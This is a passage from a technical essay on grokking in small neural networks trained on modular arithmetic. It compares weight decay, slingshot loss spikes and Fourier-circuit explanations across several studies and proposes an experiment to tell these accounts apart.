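| 0.01 | 5 of 5 | 10,100 |
| 0.03 | 5 of 5 | 4,500 |
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 | 2,300 |
| 0.3 or more | None | Never |

At the strongest weight decay settings, the weights shrank almost to zero and accuracy stayed at chance. At weaker settings, ten times as much decay made grokking about 4.4 times as fast. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) assumes that the network's corrections to its weights are proportional to the decay they counteract. If so, the weights would follow the same path at a speed proportional to λ, and ten times as much decay would make grokking ten times as fast. The measured effect is in the predicted direction but weaker.

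Not every form of regularization leads to grokking. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, the network grokked on all three seeds at two of the three dropout rates they tried. It never grokked with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the weights. The researchers suspect that the L1 penalty concentrates the computation in a few hidden units, whereas the Fourier circuit spreads it over many.

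One of Nanda and colleagues' results seems to conflict with circuit efficiency. On addition modulo 53, their networks never generalized with weight decay λ = 1 but did with λ = 5. They think the smaller addition table is so easy to memorize that only strong decay makes the Fourier circuit preferable. But according to Varma and colleagues, the strength of decay should change only how quickly the network switches circuits, not which circuit is preferable. The networks with λ = 1 may just have needed more time.

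### What a network learns and what moves it there

The Fourier circuit describes the algorithm a network has learned for modular arithmetic. If slingshots matter for generalization, they are part of what caused the network to learn it. Thilak and colleagues never proposed a different algorithm, so the two accounts can conflict only over that cause.

Nanda and colleagues' five two-layer transformers had slingshots but still learned the Fourier circuit. Each network used three to five frequencies, which explained 84 to 92% of the variation in its logits. The networks averaged 99.6% accuracy over the whole table.

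In many cases, weight decay is enough to produce grokking without slingshots. Many of the one-layer models grokked without them, and Varma and colleagues report none in most of their experiments. Slingshots are therefore not a general requirement for grokking, but the narrower claim about training without regularization remains open because nearly all of these runs used weight decay.

Nanda and colleagues' low-precision experiment suggests that rounding causes slingshots, but rounding can't explain the slingshots in their two-layer runs if they computed the loss in 64-bit arithmetic. With λ = 1 and the default ε, the margin should settle near 18, far below the 64-bit threshold of 36.7. Those spikes would then need another cause, such as curvature.

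### The run without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues also trained their one-layer transformer with λ = 0. It memorized the training data but did not grok. Excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that the circuit never began to form. At first sight this contradicts the division run, where a network without weight decay reached perfect accuracy. But the two experiments differ in almost every respect that matters:

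| | Nanda and colleagues, λ = 0 | Thilak and colleagues, division run |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Addition modulo 113 | Division modulo 97 |
| Layers | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the table used for training | 30% | 50% |
| Examples per step | All, about 3,830 | 512 |
| Usual length of a run | 40,000 steps | 500,000 steps |
| Passes through the data | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Outcome | No grokking | Grokking after about 100,000 steps |

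Run length may be the most important difference. The runs made a similar number of passes over the training data, but the one-layer network took less than half as many steps as the division network needed before its accuracy began to improve. The number of steps matters because Adam limits how far a weight can move in each one.

The fraction of the table used for training also matters. Even with weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' networks failed to grok within 40,000 epochs when trained on 20% of the table, while those trained on 60% or more generalized immediately. The one-layer network, trained on 30%, was much closer to the difficult end of this range than the division network, trained on 50%.

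The number format could also matter, but the paper does not give it for this run. If Nanda and colleagues computed the loss in 64-bit arithmetic, as they did when training with weight decay, spikes from rounding were practically impossible. At the default ε, Adam's steps would have almost stopped long before the margin reached 36.7. The run would then be an example of a network that had no spikes and did not generalize, as Thilak and colleagues would predict.

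Even so, the missing spikes are probably not why it failed to grok. Itin's runs without weight decay, on the same task and with the same share of the data used for training, did not grok either, despite some enormous spikes. The small training set and the short run are more likely explanations.

### Grokking without Adam

Networks can also grok under plain gradient descent, where neither an adaptive optimizer nor a slingshot can be responsible. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained a two-layer fully connected network on 49% of the table for addition modulo 97, using squared-error loss and no regularization. The network fitted the training data first and generalized later.

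Its weights also became periodic. In this network each hidden unit squares its input, which gives it a simple way to add angles. If the input is cos A + cos B, the square contains

2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The first term on the right contains the sum. Each hidden unit also shifts its waves by its own amounts. The output weights undo the shift for the sum, so the terms containing the sum add up across units while the others roughly cancel. Gromov derived such weights by hand and found that training with either gradient descent or AdamW produced nearly the same weights.

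This result shows that the network can form Fourier features without slingshots, Adam or weight decay, which counts against any claim that one of these is necessary for grokking in general. But under squared error, scaling up the outputs indefinitely does not keep lowering the loss, and the softmax rounding problem cannot occur, so it is unclear what the result implies for cross-entropy.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, ran an experiment closer to the division run. They trained a two-layer network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, using cross-entropy loss and weak weight decay. Under gradient descent, the network fitted the training data within a million steps, but its test accuracy stayed near chance until about ten million steps, when it jumped to 100%.

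Their theory explains the timing. Suppose the initial weights have a large scale α. Weight decay shrinks them like αe^(−λt), and until they are small, the network behaves as if its features were fixed. The initial weights lose their hold when αe^(−λt) is about 1, which happens at

t ≈ (log α) / λ

Shortly afterwards, the network starts to change its features and move towards a solution with a large margin relative to its weight norm. The proof covers binary classifiers with large initial weights and small weight decay. In the modular-addition experiment, the learning rate was 0.002 and λ was 10^-4, so a time of 1/λ is five million steps. The observed jump at ten million steps has the right order of magnitude.

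Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, reach a similar timescale for more general losses. They study

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

where w stands for the weights and F for the training loss. For small λ, the weights first move as if there were no decay, until they reach a connected set of solutions where the loss is flat. After a time of about 1/λ, they drift along that set towards smaller norms. The theorem does not guarantee that smaller norms generalize better, and Lyu and colleagues built examples in which the late phase makes a good network worse.

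Boursier and colleagues also assume that the weights stay bounded without weight decay. This excludes classifiers that fit their training data perfectly under cross-entropy, because their weights keep growing. The theorem therefore does not cover the division run, though it does explain how grokking can happen without slingshots. Boursier and colleagues also say that, to their knowledge, regression needs weight decay to produce grokking. Gromov's network seems to be a counterexample, although it used the regression loss for a classification task.

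Weight decay isn't the only way to limit the norm either. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes a network whose architecture bounds the size of its internal features. Without weight decay, it formed a clear Fourier circuit and generalized sooner than the ordinary network. Adding decay with λ = 1 made the circuit much less coherent. The result without decay agrees with Thilak and colleagues' experiment on a normalized division network.

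### How slow is gradient descent without weight decay?

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because it depends on weight decay and some networks grok without it. They suspect that gradient descent is also biased towards efficient circuits, and that this bias adds to the effect of weight decay. This is reasonable, because a network that keeps growing its logits can grow them more with an efficient circuit for the same weight norm. Over long training, gradient descent on cross-entropy also moves towards solutions with a large margin relative to their norm, which is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency.

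The difficulty is speed. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate of 10^100 steps, which comes from an experiment that Lyu and colleagues ran without weight decay. Lyu and colleagues measured time as the sum of the learning rates, not the number of steps, and they divided the learning rate by the current loss, so it rose as the loss fell. Test accuracy climbed from about 0% to 100% between times 10^100 and 10^10,000. At a constant learning rate of 0.002, one unit of time takes 500 steps, so 10^100 steps would not reach the start of the climb.

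The same numbers imply a margin too large for 32-bit arithmetic. The loss falls roughly like 1/t, so the margin grows roughly like log t and would be about 230 at t = 10^100. The gradients for every answer would round to zero long before the margin got that large. So either the division transformer could generalize at far smaller margins than Lyu and colleagues' network, or slow margin growth did not make it generalize.

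Adam may remove part of the difficulty, since it is far faster than gradient descent in linear classifiers. But the solution it approaches there has a large margin relative to the largest single weight, and nobody has shown that the Fourier circuit is also efficient by that measure. Either Adam's preference for such solutions or the spikes could therefore supply the effect missing from Varma and colleagues' explanation.

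### How a spike could help the circuit

Nanda and colleagues suggest that slingshots are a form of implicit regularization that favours the simpler general solution when there is no weight decay. If so, the accounts are complementary, because the Fourier circuit is the solution the network learns and slingshots are one way training can reach it.

But a slingshot can't simply do what weight decay does, because the last-layer norm grows over a cycle instead of falling. Nothing steadily shrinks the weights behind the memorized answers, so those answers would have to be removed in another way. A spike might damage them more than it damages the circuit, because each memorized answer depends on details of the weights that serve only a few examples. As the network recovers, its outputs could then depend more on the surviving circuit. This is a guess, but it would explain accuracy that rises in steps.

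A spike is unlikely to produce the complete Fourier circuit by chance, because the circuit requires coordinated values across many weights and so occupies a tiny part of the space of possible weights. Nanda and colleagues make this argument against the idea that networks find the circuit through a random walk, and they also point to the progress measures, which improve long before accuracy does. The argument is weaker against the idea that spikes only help a partly formed circuit develop.

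*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* offers some evidence that spikes help networks generalize but are not required. In runs it describes, limiting the length of the gradient made the spikes smaller, and the networks still generalized, but more slowly. However, limiting the gradient can also affect training outside the spikes, and Itin found no clear slowdown from a similar limit in runs with weight decay.

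### Following the circuit through a slingshot cycle

The most direct way to compare the accounts is to track restricted and excluded loss through several slingshot cycles in a network without weight decay. If the circuit grows gradually and the spikes are a side effect, restricted loss should fall and excluded loss should rise between spikes, with little lasting change across each spike. If the spikes build the circuit, both losses should stay nearly flat between spikes and shift at each one. If the spikes only remove memorization, the circuit should strengthen between spikes, and the memorized part should shrink after each one.

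Thilak and colleagues found that features change mostly around the spikes, which suggests that the Fourier circuit grows in steps. The closest existing measurement suggests gradual growth instead. Nanda and colleagues plotted excluded loss for one of their two-layer transformers with slingshots, and it changed fairly smoothly before the network grokked. But that network was trained with weight decay, which could have built the circuit regardless of the spikes. No one seems to have published this measurement for a network trained without weight decay.

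The comparison should include a measure that ignores scale, because spikes shrink the logits, which changes both losses even if the circuit stays the same. One option is the Gini coefficient, which Nanda and colleagues used to measure how strongly the weights are concentrated in a few frequencies. Another is the share of the logits' variation that the key frequencies explain.

The key frequencies come from the finished network, which is a problem if a run never groks. In that case, Nanda and colleagues suggest removing each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and recording the largest loss.

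Addition is the easiest task for this test, since Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots and generalization there too. The original division task must first be converted to subtraction, which is possible because every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 modulo 97. For example, 5 is 5^1 and 3 is 5^70. Subtracting the exponents gives −69, which is 27 modulo 96, and 5^27 is 34, the correct answer to 5 ÷ 3. Researchers can order the numbers by these exponents, treat 0 separately, and look for the same rotations in the division network. They can then check whether the rotations appear between the spikes or at them.
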